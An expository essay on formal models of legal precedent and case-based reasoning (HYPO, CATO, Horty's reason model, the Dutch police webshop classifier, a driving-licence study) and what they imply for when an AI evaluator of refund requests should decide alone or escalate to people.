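Morello and Ciabattoni, who work with court cases about suspected drugs in vehicles, treat a factor as a pattern of facts that always favours the same litigant. In their data, vehicle contents that suggest drugs always favour the government. The model depends on this assumption because someone who doesn't know which side a feature favours can't say whether its presence makes a new case stronger or weaker than the precedent.

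Evidence supports some directions. For example, Van Woerkom bases the direction for age on research showing that older people tend to reoffend less. Other directions are policy choices, such as whether a marketplace should treat a customer's long purchase history as a reason for generosity.

The model has difficulty when a factor's direction depends on the other facts. Van Woerkom takes an example from the legal theorists Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. If a jogger lists rain as a factor against jogging and stays in on a hot, dry day, that precedent forces the jogger to stay in on a hot, rainy day too. The model cannot represent how heat and rain interact because it compares each factor separately.

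Opened packaging could cause the same error at a refund desk. It counts against customers who have changed their minds, because the seller can no longer sell the product as new. If a customer reports a defect, however, opened packaging suggests they tried the product. Suppose the marketplace lists opened packaging as a factor for refusal and has refused a customer who reported a defect in a product that was still sealed. The next customer reports the same defect after opening the box. Under the model, the second request is even weaker, so the precedent requires a refusal, although opening the box should have helped the customer's case.

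This error is worse than an unnecessary escalation because no one reviews a request that looks settled. If people notice the interaction in time, they can split the factor in two, so that "opened after a change of mind" favours refusal and "opened before reporting a defect" favours approval.

A more cautious option is to leave the values unranked. The definition that Odekerken and colleagues use allows two values of a dimension to have no order between them. A precedent then applies only if the new case has the same value. With "sealed" and "opened" unranked, the refusal of the sealed product would not apply to the opened one, and the request would be undecided. The marketplace could do this for every feature whose direction it doubts, but this would leave more cases undecided and would not help with features whose direction it had no reason to doubt.

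### Do precedents lay down rules?

On a rival view, a court that decides a case also lays down a rule, and the rule is what binds later courts. In the strict version, a later court without the power to overrule must apply the rule wherever its conditions are met. The legal theorist Larry Alexander is the best-known defender of this version. His *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* (2011) compares three models of precedent and concludes that only one is both constraining and coherent.

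Alexander's worry about constraint is partly justified for the result model. A later court is free to decide differently if the new case has even one new factor favoring the side that lost the earlier one, and real disputes nearly always differ in some way. A broad rule such as "approve whenever the seller is at fault" would settle the four seller-at-fault requests that the two refund precedents leave undecided. Its results would also be easier to predict, and an evaluator that followed it would escalate less.

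The result model also ignores the reasons the court gave. Mullins relates the model to the view of the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, who held that a precedent binds through its material facts and its outcome. In his view, the court's stated reasons may help later readers work out which facts were material, but they are not binding in themselves. Suppose the manager who approved the late return had written, "We pay whenever the seller is at fault, whatever the customer's history." Under the result model, a request where the seller is at fault and the customer has had an earlier refund would still be undecided, although the manager's statement seems to cover it. Horty's later reason model makes such statements binding.

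One argument for the result model is that courts distinguish precedents, which they could not do if precedents were strict rules. Read as a strict rule, the manager's sentence would also cover a customer who has had forty refunds, a case the manager may never have had in mind. The result model extends a decision only to cases that contain no new reason to decide differently, at least among the listed factors. It also requires only the facts and the outcome, so it works when the court gave no reasons or several judges gave different ones.

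With a fixed list of factors, the two views are more similar than they seem. The late return case forces approval in exactly those requests where the seller admits fault and the customer has had no earlier refund, which can be written as a rule with two conditions. The views differ on which conditions belong in the rule and who may remove them. The result model keeps every condition that might have helped the winner, whereas a court that announces a rule removes the conditions it considers irrelevant.

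Supporters of rules can add that whoever draws up the list of factors has already made this kind of choice. In the case of the snail in the ginger beer, a list with the factor "sold a contaminated drink" produces a narrower precedent than one with the factor "sold a dangerous product". With the result model, one can work out exactly what follows from each description, but not which description is right.

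How broadly an AI evaluator should apply a stored rule depends largely on who wrote it. A manager who decides a case and states a broad rule has taken responsibility for its breadth, so the evaluator has good reason to follow it. But when a language model derives the rule from someone else's decision, that person may never have agreed to drop any of the decision's conditions. The narrower reading is then safer because it does not attribute to people decisions they never made, although it sends them more requests.

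## When does a difference justify departing from a precedent?

No two disputes have exactly the same facts, so a party who dislikes a precedent can always point to some difference. Courts accept only some of these differences as grounds for deciding the other way. In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about such differences in US trade secrets law, which protects valuable information that its owner has tried to keep secret. Bench-Capon describes HYPO as the most influential project in AI and law in *HYPO's Legacy*.

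### Arguments about differences

HYPO compared its 33 precedents on 13 dimensions and set out each argument in three steps. First, one side cites a precedent that its side won and that has a lot in common with the new case. Second, the opponent distinguishes that precedent and cites counterexamples, which are precedents at least as close to the new case that went the other way. Third, the first side answers, for instance by distinguishing the counterexamples or by finding a case that its side won despite the same weakness.

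In a dispute about the manufacture of blind rivets, for example, the plaintiff could cite Space Aero v Darling, which an earlier plaintiff had won. The defendant could reply that the new plaintiff, unlike the one in Space Aero, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders. The defendant could also cite two counterexamples. One shared two dimensions with the new dispute, while Space Aero shared three, but HYPO treated the two precedents as equally close because it ranked one precedent closer than another only if the first shared everything the second shared and something more.

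As in the result model, a difference helps the opponent only if it makes the new case weaker for the side that cited the precedent.

Ashley and Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students which differences between cases they could use in an argument. CATO replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, arranged in a hierarchy where each one supports or undermines a broader conclusion. For example, deception supports the conclusion that the defendant used questionable means to get the information, and reverse engineering undermines it. If the new case lacks a factor that helped the winner of the earlier case but has another that supports the same conclusion, the side that cited the precedent can play down the difference. The opponent can stress the difference if nothing else in the new case supports that conclusion.

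Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, describe two ways to play down a difference between cases. A factor can substitute for a missing one or cancel an extra one. In their example, a plaintiff took security measures, as the winner of an earlier case had, but also told outsiders the secret. The disclosure distinguishes the earlier case, but the plaintiff had placed restrictions on the outsiders, and these may cancel the disclosure. Bench-Capon and Atkinson leave the court to decide whether the restrictions are enough.

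At a refund desk, each of these moves would need something different from the stored criteria:

| Move | Example | What the evaluator must have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Cite a case | The marketplace approved another late return when the seller was at fault | Past cases with their factors and outcomes |
| Distinguish it | That customer had a receipt | Every factor in the past case, and the side each one favours |
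| Offer a counterexample | The marketplace refused a similar request | Refusals as well as approvals |
| Show that a weakness is not fatal | The marketplace once approved a request despite an earlier refund | Cases that a customer won with the same weakness |
| Play down a distinction | A bank statement proves the purchase as well as a receipt does | A hierarchy that links both to proof of purchase |
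| Stress a distinction | Nothing else on file proves the purchase | The same hierarchy and a complete file |

An evaluator that keeps only a rubric can make none of these moves, because it has no cases to cite.

HYPO produced arguments for both sides and was not designed to predict who would win, but researchers later tested a version of it as a predictor on about 185 trade secrets cases. It made no prediction in 50 of them and was correct in 93% of the rest. Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a successor built for prediction, was correct in 92% and abstained only once. These figures imply that IBP correctly predicted at least 34 of the 50 cases on which HYPO abstained, so many of them were not especially hard to predict.

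### The reason model

Horty developed the reason model from a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. It uses the facts and outcome, as the result model does, but adds the reason the court gave, which consists of one or more of the factors that favoured the winner.

Mullins sets out the definitions. Let X be the factors in a precedent that side s won, and let R be the stated reason. The decision ranks some sets of factors above others. For a set U that favours the losing side and a set V that favours s,

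U < V if U ⊆ against(X) and R ⊆ V

The stated reason outweighs all the factors that favored the loser in that case, and so does any larger set of factors for the winner that includes the reason. A case base is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors both above and below another. A court may decide a new case for either side if it gives a reason and the case base remains consistent once the decision is added. An outcome is forced if every possible decision for the other side would make the case base inconsistent.

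Suppose a second marketplace uses the same four factors as the first but has only one decision on file. The seller admitted fault, the customer had a receipt and the deadline had passed. The manager approved the refund and gave the seller's fault as the reason. Lateness was the only factor against approval, so the decision gives this ranking:

{late} < {fault}

It also ranks lateness below fault and a receipt together, but not below a receipt alone, because the manager did not rely on the receipt.

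In case A, the seller admits fault and the deadline has passed, but the customer has no receipt. Under the result model this request is undecided, because the earlier customer had a receipt. To apply the reason model, one checks whether the marketplace could refuse. Lateness is the only factor that favours refusal, so it would have to be the reason. The refusal would then give the opposite ranking:

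{fault} < {late}

This contradicts the manager's decision, so approval is forced.

In case B, the seller admits fault, the deadline has passed and the customer has had an earlier refund. The result model leaves this request undecided too, because the receipt is missing and the earlier refund is new. Under the reason model, the marketplace still cannot refuse because of lateness alone, since that would again rank fault below lateness. But it could refuse because of the earlier refund, which would give two new rankings:

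{fault} < {earlier refund}
{fault} < {late, earlier refund}

The marketplace could refuse or approve the request without contradicting the first decision, because the manager never weighed an earlier refund against anything. Approving it because of the seller's fault would rank fault above lateness and an earlier refund together.

The marketplace may therefore distinguish the precedent in case B only if its reason includes the earlier refund. *Protected Reasons and Precedential Constraint* (Mullins, 2020) connects this restriction with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a protected reason, which combines a reason to do something with a reason not to act on certain opposing considerations. Whoever decides case B may still think that lateness matters, but may not refuse because of lateness alone.

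Distinguishing a precedent leaves the old rankings in place and adds new ones, so the new ruling also limits later rulings. If the marketplace refuses case B because of the earlier refund, it must also refuse an on-time customer whose seller is at fault but who has had an earlier refund and has no receipt. If it approves case B because of the seller's fault, it must approve every later request in which the seller is at fault, as far as these four factors go.

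### What the evaluator records as its reason

The manager could have approved the first request for a different reason. The facts and the outcome are the same in every column of this table, and only the recorded reason changes:

| New request | Reason: seller's fault | Reason: receipt | Reason: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, late (case A) | Approve | Undecided | Undecided |
| Receipt, late | Undecided | Approve | Undecided |
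| Fault, receipt, late | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Fault, late, earlier refund (case B) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

When the reason includes both factors, the results are the same as in the result model. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as the special case in which the reason contains every factor that favoured the winner. Leaving a factor out of the reason removes a condition, which doubles the number of combinations the reason settles. If ten factors favoured the winner, a reason that names one of them therefore settles 512 times as many combinations as a reason that names all ten.

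The reason an evaluator records therefore affects which later cases it decides alone and which it escalates. Broad reasons save a great deal of work. CATO's 26 factors allow more than 67 million comparisons between a set of factors for the plaintiff and a set for the defendant, and courts will only ever rule on a tiny fraction of them.

Bench-Capon notes that Horty does not say how to choose the reason for a decision. When the manager gave no reason, the narrow reading is safer, as it is with rules that a language model derives. The evaluator should then record every factor that favoured the winner as the reason, and shorten the list only when the manager confirms the shorter reason.

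The evaluator must also store the facts that the reason outweighed, because the rule "approve if the seller is at fault" alone would approve case B too.

Liu and colleagues also connect the reason model with classifiers, programs that assign an outcome to each combination of features. Their classifiers have a third output, a question mark, for cases that could go either way. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier respects all its precedents and never changes an outcome because a case has become stronger for the winner. This suggests a test for an AI evaluator. If it approves a request and then refuses the same request with a receipt added, no consistent case base could contain both decisions, whatever reasons the evaluator gives.

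### Narrowing a reason afterwards

Someone who wants to refuse case A might object that the first customer had a receipt. Under HYPO and CATO, this counts as a distinction because the earlier winner had an advantage that is now missing. Horty disagrees. Since the manager treated the seller's fault as enough, he regards such an objection as a way of overruling the earlier decision. Lamond counts it as a second common way of distinguishing, and thinks that for most purposes it does not matter whether one calls it distinguishing or reinterpreting the earlier reason.

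Courts do depart from precedents because of differences between cases. Under an old English doctrine, an employee who injured a fellow employee was liable for the injury, and their employer was not. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading the earlier precedents as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

Mullins calls this practice restrictive reinterpretation and proves that, without limits, it turns the reason model into the result model. Later courts can keep adding factors from the old facts to the old reason until the reason includes every factor that favoured the winner. The stated reason then has no binding force of its own. Narrowing a reason also removes rankings from the case base, whereas distinguishing adds them. Mullins therefore classes it as a restricted form of overruling and sees good grounds to reserve it for courts with the power to overrule.

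Related decisions can make narrowing harder to defend. Suppose the marketplace approves a second late return because the seller was at fault, and this customer had photographs of the defect but no receipt. A later manager could still claim that the first approval depended on the receipt and the second on the photographs, and then refuse a customer who has neither. Mullins thinks this would be formally possible but look opportunistic, since both decisions gave the same reason.

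An evaluator should probably not narrow a recorded reason on its own. If the reason leads to a result that looks wrong, the evaluator can escalate the request and let the manager decide whether the reason was too broad.

Listing "no receipt" as a factor that favours refusal would have much the same effect. Case A would then contain a new factor, and the marketplace could distinguish the precedent in the ordinary way. Mullins objects that the absence of something that helps one side does not always help the other, and that someone must decide whether a file that doesn't mention a receipt means there was none. For example, bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against a defendant, but not bribing anyone doesn't count in the defendant's favour. An evaluator should record "no receipt" and "unknown" separately, or a missing fact could become a reason to refuse.

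### Is analogy a separate way of reasoning?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates precedent, where the later case counts as the same as the earlier one, from analogy, where it is only similar. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who defend the strict rule view of precedent in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008), doubt that analogy is a distinct way of reasoning. They argue that any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a judge needs some way to decide which similarities matter. If the judge uses a general standard, the judge is applying a rule, perhaps one invented for the occasion. Otherwise, the judge is making an ordinary moral judgement about the new case, and the earlier case contributes nothing to it.

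A well-known line of cases seems to support them. Courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. According to Bench-Capon, the link was that they were all dangerous, but not visibly so. A sceptic can say that this phrase is a rule, and that anyone who has the rule doesn't need the comparison with the car.

Lamond, in *Analogical Reasoning in the Common Law* (2014), replies that courts use analogies for different purposes, some easier to defend than others. They may use decided cases to classify unfamiliar facts. Someone at the refund desk could likewise consult past rulings on emailed invoices to decide whether a bank statement counts as a receipt. Lamond defends this practice because it makes decisions depend less on the decision-maker's personal views. Courts may also settle an open question by looking at another branch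 of the same doctrine, much as a marketplace might consult its rulings on exchanges when deciding refunds. Lamond agrees more with the sceptics about analogies with an entirely different doctrine, which would be like deciding refunds by the rules for suspending sellers. These analogies can help keep the law coherent, but Lamond thinks they deserve a smaller role than they often get.

Horty's work answers a different part of the objection, that a precedent must be either a strict rule or no constraint at all. A manager who thinks lateness should defeat the claim in case A must still approve it, so the precedent does more than inform the manager's moral judgement. But the same manager may refuse the claim in case B, which a strict rule about sellers at fault would not allow.

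The sceptics could answer that this is still a theory of rules, only more flexible ones. Mullins notes in the 2020 article that Horty has shown that the reason model imposes the same constraints as a theory in which courts follow rules but may narrow them when a new case has a distinguishing factor. It may therefore matter little to an evaluator whether the constraint is described as a ranking or as a rule that allows exceptions.

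The sceptics seem to be right about undecided cases. Whoever rules on case B has to make a fresh judgement, and that judgement does not follow from the precedent even if it is called an analogy.

### Relevant and trivial differences

Under the reason model, a court can distinguish a precedent with any new factor that favours the other side, however weak. Even if the earlier refund in case B was for two dollars, six years ago, a refusal would still be consistent with the precedent, but few people would think it justified.

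IBP included a statistical test of how much a factor matters. Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus, who built it, labelled a factor a "knockout" if its presence increased the favoured side's chance of winning by at least 80% over the baseline and the law clearly encouraged or condemned the behaviour. They labelled it "weak" if the increase was less than 20%. IBP did not treat an issue as raised if only weak factors were present. This is a reasonable way to filter out trivial differences when there are many decided cases. It cannot assess a factor that appears for the first time, and it measures how courts have treated a factor, including any mistakes they made.

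CATO's hierarchy offers a different test, under which a difference matters less when something else in the case supports the same conclusion. But the result depends on how people drew the hierarchy. Suppose the marketplace approved a late return because a receipt proved the purchase, and the next late customer has a bank statement instead. The precedent forces approval if it ranks "proof of purchase" above lateness, but leaves the request undecided if it ranks only "receipt" above lateness. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon reports a result by Ilaria Canavotto and Horty that some cases are forced only with the hierarchy and others only without it. He concludes that the hierarchy's broader factors should help to explain decisions but not constrain them.

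The purpose of the earlier decision may be a better guide. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that researchers in AI and law generally explain a preference between factors by the purpose or social value that the decision promotes. Suppose the marketplace refuses repeat customers to deter abuse. A recall then matters, because someone who returns a recalled product is probably not abusing the policy, while the colour of the packaging has no bearing on abuse. But someone has to know why the marketplace made the earlier decision and judge whether the new fact affects that purpose.

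A formal test that works from a fixed list of factors cannot distinguish the recall from the colour of the packaging if neither is on the list. Hypothetical cases, which Rissland had worked on and which gave HYPO its name, may help here. One changes a feature of a case and asks whether the outcome should change too. For example, one could ask the manager who made the decision whether the marketplace would still have refused the repeat customer if the manufacturer had recalled the product, or if the box had been blue. The manager can probably answer both questions quickly, even without a general account of which differences matter. Bench-Capon thinks the finished HYPO system made less use of hypothetical cases than one might have hoped. A language model could now write hundreds of them for each precedent, but the manager would have time to answer only a few, so the model would need some skill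 at picking differences that might matter.

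## What happens to cases that precedents leave undecided?

A court has to decide every case it hears, even if no precedent settles it, but an evaluator can pass such a case to a person. The Dutch police have built this option into the web-shop classifier that the earlier examples came from. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes the classifier in detail.

According to *Taking down malicious webshops* (Ekhart, 2022), the police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud a year, more than their national reporting centre could handle. Many of the shops complained about are honest and have only had trouble with a delivery service. No legal rule defines a fraudulent shop, so analysts compare each shop with others they have already judged. Mistakes are serious because shops judged fraudulent go offline, and those judged trustworthy can go on a list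 that the police consult when new complaints arrive.

The software downloads a shop's web pages, extracts features such as its VAT number, and checks some of them against outside registers. It uses hand-written rules to identify which factors are present, then compares them with the factors of earlier shops. It advises that the shop is trustworthy or fraudulent, or leaves the case undecided, and an analyst checks the result.

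In one sample, a shop seems trustworthy because its VAT and Chamber of Commerce numbers are valid, as they were for an earlier shop. According to the advice, the result would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can check by making a payment. Such suggestions are meant to keep analysts from relying too much on the software.

### Which missing facts matter

Some facts take work to establish. Software can search a shop's pages for terms and conditions, though it may miss them, but a person has to start a purchase to find out whether a payment option is fake. Odekerken and colleagues therefore let the system record every value that a dimension might still have. A completion is one way of filling in all the missing facts. The design uses four concepts:

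- The justification status of a case with complete facts is the outcome that the precedents force, or "undecided" if they force none.
- A case is stable if every completion has the same justification status, so that no missing fact could change the result.
- A missing fact is relevant if, in at least one completion, changing that fact alone would change the result.
- A result is possible if at least one completion has it. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases*, added this concept to control which rulings an analyst may store.

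In their main example, a new shop has no trustmark and 6 complaints. The software has found no terms page but may have missed one, and nobody has tested the payment option. The three precedents from the earlier table give these results:

| Terms page | Fake payment option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Undecided |
| Yes | No | Undecided |
| No | Yes | Unfavourable |
| Yes | Yes | Unfavourable |

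The payment option is relevant, but the terms page is not. An analyst starts a purchase and discovers that the payment option is fake. Precedent 3 was an unfavourable decision about a shop with a terms page, a fake payment option and only 2 complaints. It now forces an unfavourable outcome for the new shop, whether or not that shop has a terms page. The case is now stable, so the analyst can stop investigating.

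If the payment option had worked, the case would also have been stable, but it would have stayed undecided whatever else the analyst learned about the four dimensions, so it would have needed a ruling.

The same test can show from the start that an investigation is unnecessary. Suppose a shop has a trustmark, a terms page and 4 complaints, and nobody has tested its payment option. Precedent 1 forces a favourable outcome whether the payment option is real or fake, because an analyst once trusted a similar shop with a fake payment option and 10 complaints.

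At the refund desk, the test shows that the missing delivery date never changes the result when only the late return and repeat customer cases are on file. In all sixteen combinations, the result depends only on whether the seller was at fault and whether the customer has had an earlier refund. Asking the warehouse for the date would not help the evaluator, although a manager who has to rule on an undecided request might still want to know it.

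Checking every completion could take a long time, since six unknown dimensions with six possible values each have 46,656 completions. But if the values of every dimension are fully ranked, it is enough to check the completions most and least favourable to the shop. If both have the same status, so does every completion between them. Unranked values make the check slower because there may be many best and worst completions.

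### Adding the analyst's ruling to the case base

When an analyst rules on an undecided case whose facts are complete, the ruling can be added to the case base and settle later cases. In *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, Odekerken and Bex (2020) first proposed the police system and expected its software to classify more shops as these rulings accumulated.

One ruling can settle many later cases. Suppose the shop with 6 complaints and no trustmark has a working payment option and definitely has no terms page. If the analyst rules in its favour, every later shop with at most 6 complaints and no fake payment option must get a favourable outcome, whether or not it has a trustmark or a terms page. If the analyst rules against it, every later shop with at least 6 complaints and neither a trustmark nor a terms page must get an unfavourable outcome, even if its payment option works. An analyst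 thinking about one shop may not realise this, so before storing a ruling, the software should probably show which other cases it would settle.

The analyst may also want to rule before all the facts are in. Odekerken and colleagues allow the case base to store such a ruling, on the understanding that it holds for every completion. They use the possible results to work out which rulings would keep the case base consistent:

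| Possible results | Store as favourable? | Store as unfavourable? | Investigate further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable only | Adds nothing | Not allowed | Adds nothing |
| Unfavourable only | Not allowed | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Undecided only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Favourable or undecided | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Unfavourable or undecided | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
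| Favourable or unfavourable, with or without undecided | Not allowed | Not allowed | Required |

This is useful when the analyst is sure that the missing facts don't matter, but risky when the analyst is only guessing what they are. In the main example, the analyst may store an unfavourable ruling before anyone tests the payment option. Because the ruling covers every completion, including a shop with a terms page and a working payment option, it would force an unfavourable outcome for every later shop with no trustmark and at least 6 complaints.

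An analyst who meant "this payment option is probably fake, but I have no time to check" would have condemned many shops whose payment options work. An AI evaluator that learns from human rulings could make the same mistake. When a fact is missing, it should ask the person making the ruling whether they consider the fact unimportant or have assumed an answer.

### When the analyst rejects a forced outcome

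Analysts can also disagree with a result that the precedents force. The four ways to keep the case base consistent suit different reasons for disagreeing. Suppose a new shop has the same facts as precedent 3 except that it has 4 complaints instead of 2. Precedent 3 forces an unfavourable outcome, but the analyst thinks the shop is honest:

| What the analyst believes | What to do | Effect on later cases |
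|---|---|---|
| The payment option is real and failed only during a brief outage | Correct the new shop's facts and store the ruling | Precedent 3 stays in force |
| The shop in precedent 3 had 20 complaints, and someone typed 2 | Correct precedent 3 and store the new ruling | Precedent 3 no longer applies to shops with fewer than 20 complaints |
| The decision in precedent 3 was wrong | Remove it and store the new ruling | Some cases that precedent 3 settled become undecided |
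| The new shop is an exception | Leave the new ruling out | The next shop with the same facts gets an unfavourable outcome |

Storing the new ruling is optional in the second and third rows. Odekerken and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst and suggest that future software could find the smallest revision of the case base that would allow a new ruling to be added.

The exception is the most troublesome. If the analyst can say what makes the shop exceptional, but that feature is not on the list of dimensions, none of the four options records the gap in the case base.

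### A test on driving licences

Odekerken gives no figures for how often the web-shop classifier returns "undecided" or how often analysts reject its advice. An experiment at the Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification, which decides whether people are healthy enough to drive, does provide such figures. The office uses clear rules to settle many applications automatically, and medical experts decide the rest. *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, 2024) tested how well precedents predict the experts' decisions, using 30,584 of those decisions.

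They compared the result model with a simpler method that copies the outcome of the most similar past case. They also tested a combination, which uses the forced outcome if the precedents force exactly one and otherwise copies the outcome of the most similar case. Each method predicted the decisions in 7,630 cases that were not in its case base.

The precedents forced a single outcome in 2,926 cases, or 38%. Of the other 4,704 cases, 2,657 contained free text, in which experts record observations that don't fit any other field. The result model could not compare these cases because the texts have no natural order. In the remaining 2,047 cases, the precedents forced either no outcome or both outcomes. Nouwens and colleagues don't report the number of each.

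The study's abstract describes the combination as the most accurate method, but in its results table similarity alone is slightly more accurate, at 91.8% against 91.2%. The table below gives the breakdown. The counts, the 86.3% and the 91.8% come from the study, and the other percentages were calculated from its tables.

| Test cases | Number | Forced outcome matched the experts | Most similar case matched the experts |
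|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome forced | 2,926 | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| Free text | 2,657 | – | 86.3% |
| No outcome or both outcomes forced | 2,047 | – | About 94% |
| All | 7,630 | – | 91.8% |

The calculation uses two more versions of the result model, which differed only in their default answer. The first answered "fit to drive" unless the precedents forced only "unfit", so all 1,846 of its "unfit" answers were forced, and 1,714 of them matched the experts. The second answered "unfit" by default, so all 1,080 of its "fit" answers were forced, and 1,028 of them matched. In total, 2,742 of the 2,926 forced answers matched the experts.

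The combination had 6,961 matches in total, so the other 4,219 must have come from similarity, which matched in 89.7% of the 4,704 cases without a single forced outcome. Similarity alone had 7,004 matches, so 2,785 of them were in the forced cases. This assumes that similarity gave the same answers in both tests, though ties between equally similar cases may have caused small differences.

Similarity did slightly better than precedent even in cases that the precedents seemed to settle. The main reason appears to be that the experts' decisions contradict one another. Nouwens and colleagues applied a measure from van Woerkom and co-authors and found that only 54.5% of the 15,843 cases without free text were consistent, meaning that no other case forced the opposite outcome.

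One mistaken decision can contradict many correct ones, so the 45.5% figure is not the experts' error rate. Suppose an expert mistakenly passes an applicant with very poor eyesight. That decision implies that everyone with better eyesight who is at least as healthy in other respects is also fit to drive, so it contradicts every refusal among them. A similarity method is less vulnerable to such a mistake because it copies the decision only for applicants who closely resemble this one.

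The office's experts traced some wrong predictions to dimensions whose values had been ranked in the wrong order, rather than to contradictions. Nouwens and colleagues point out that experts may consider facts that are not on the list, and that different experts may decide the same case differently. So the software is not always wrong when its prediction differs from the expert's decision.

### Should "undecided" trigger escalation?

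If the driving office automated the cases with one forced outcome and escalated the rest, experts would still decide 62% of the cases. Of the automated outcomes, 6.3% would differ from the experts' decisions. People may therefore disagree with a forced outcome, at least when the case base contains this many contradictions.

Whether precedents force a single outcome is also a poor guide to how hard a case is to predict. In cases without free text, similarity matched the experts about as often when precedents forced no single outcome (94%) as when they did (95.2%). Escalating the cases with no forced outcome would send 41% of this group to experts but catch only about 46% of the cases where similarity and the experts disagreed, slightly more than the 41% expected from escalating the same number at random.

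Free text would have been a more efficient trigger, since cases containing it made up 35% of the test set but 58% of the similarity method's mismatches. One reason may be that the method treated any two different texts as equally dissimilar, whether they described a minor complaint or a serious illness.

The calculations that separate free text from the other cases are less certain than the rest. Free text appeared in 48% of all decisions but, by the study's count, in only 35% of the test cases. A random sample of this size should be much closer to 48%, and Nouwens and colleagues do not explain the difference.

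These results count against using "undecided" to find likely errors, but not against using it to find questions on which nobody has ruled, which the result model was built to identify. Even for that purpose, an evaluator should distinguish the situations that the driving study groups together. An undecided case needs a ruling. A case in which the precedents force both outcomes needs someone to resolve a contradiction between old decisions, and a case with free text needs someone to read it. An unstable case may only need a missing fact. If the evaluator escalates all of them with the same message, the reviewer has to work out what kind of help is needed.

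Nouwens and colleagues conclude that fully automatic decisions are not feasible at the driving office, but that a tool to support its experts might be feasible. In informal discussions, staff particularly liked that the tool could reveal inconsistent decisions and changes in practice over time. An organisation that wants to use its past decisions as precedents for an AI evaluator could first check them for inconsistencies in the same way. If nearly half of them contradict other decisions, the fact that an outcome is "forced" by precedent will not be a reliable reason to leave people out of the decision.

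### Features missing from the list

The result model compares cases only on the listed dimensions, so an unlisted feature cannot make a case undecided. If a case's listed facts match or exceed those of a precedent, the precedent forces the same outcome, even if nobody had seen that kind of case when the precedent was decided.

This is a practical problem for the police because fraudsters adapt. Odekerken and Bex cite researchers who spent several years detecting counterfeit shops on Dutch web addresses and found that the shops' operators had adjusted to the researchers' first detection system. Suppose fraudsters start taking over honest shops that have closed, along with their trustmarks and terms pages. Such a shop has no complaints yet, so precedent 1 forces a favourable outcome. The case is also stable, because the outcome is the same whether or not the payment option is fake. The analyst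 would be told that no further investigation could change the advice, even though checking who now owns the shop might reveal the fraud.

The problem can get worse as the case base grows. If past decisions settle 90% of ordinary refund requests, they will probably also settle about 90% of requests with an unlisted feature, as long as that feature is unrelated to the listed ones. An evaluator with few precedents would escalate many of those requests, though not because of the unlisted feature. An evaluator with a long record would decide most of them itself.

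The police design depends on analysts to find missing factors. An analyst who disagrees with the advice because the list lacks a factor can add that factor to the case. The system stores the addition, and a specialist can later use it to write software and rules that detect the factor in other shops. This can work because an analyst checks the advice even when a precedent forces the outcome. If an AI evaluator escalates only undecided cases, people will never see the forced cases where they could have noticed a missing factor.

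Once someone notices the missing factor, adding it can turn a wrongly forced case into an undecided one. At the refund desk, the manager could add "the manufacturer has recalled the product" as a factor that favours approval and record that the repeat customer case involved no recall. The new request would then have a reason for approval that the old one lacked, so the old refusal would no longer settle it, and the manager would not have to reverse any decision.

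However, the manager has to go back and find out whether the old case involved a recall. Marking this as unknown would extend the old refusal to recalled products, although it looks like the more cautious choice. Under Odekerken and colleagues' definition of an incomplete precedent, a ruling with a missing fact applies to every value that the fact might have. The missing record would therefore be treated as a decision by the manager that a recall does not matter. To avoid this, the operator of an evaluator would need either the full file of each old case or a separate label for facts that nobody considered at the time.

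Adding new factors also takes skill. Odekerken expects police experts would find it hard to extend the system's rules themselves, and suggests giving them a tool that shows the effect of each change.

Randomly checking forced cases might help people notice what the list lacks, but it could be slow. If an unlisted feature matters in one forced request out of 500, and people review 1% of forced requests at random, they will see such a request about once in every 50,000 forced requests. An evaluator could also record any apparently important fact that does not fit the listed fields, as the medical experts do, and then escalate the case even if a precedent forces the outcome. But it would have to judge which unlisted facts are important without help from a comparison of listed dimensions.

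## How can one tell that a written rubric does not settle a case?

An evaluator that stores a rubric but no past cases can still check whether the written criteria lead to a single answer. They may not, because two criteria conflict, a criterion has several reasonable readings, or the rubric omits something that matters. Conflict is the easiest of these to test for, and omission is by far the hardest.

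### Conflicting criteria

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, score the two answers on four criteria:

| Criterion | Met by | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
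| Mentions the cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Score of A | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score of B | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The rubric allows both weightings and everything between them, so a judge who picks either answer has added something to the rubric. Pan and colleagues say a verdict has "specification support" only if every weighting the rubric allows favours the same answer.

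To test for this, let x be +1 for each criterion that favours A, −1 for each that favours B, and 0 for each that favours neither. A weighting w gives every criterion a share of the total weight, and the gap between the two scores is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where d is the number of criteria. The smallest and largest gaps that any admissible weighting can produce form the utility interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the rubric supports A, and if the whole interval is below zero, it supports B. In the travel example, the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither.

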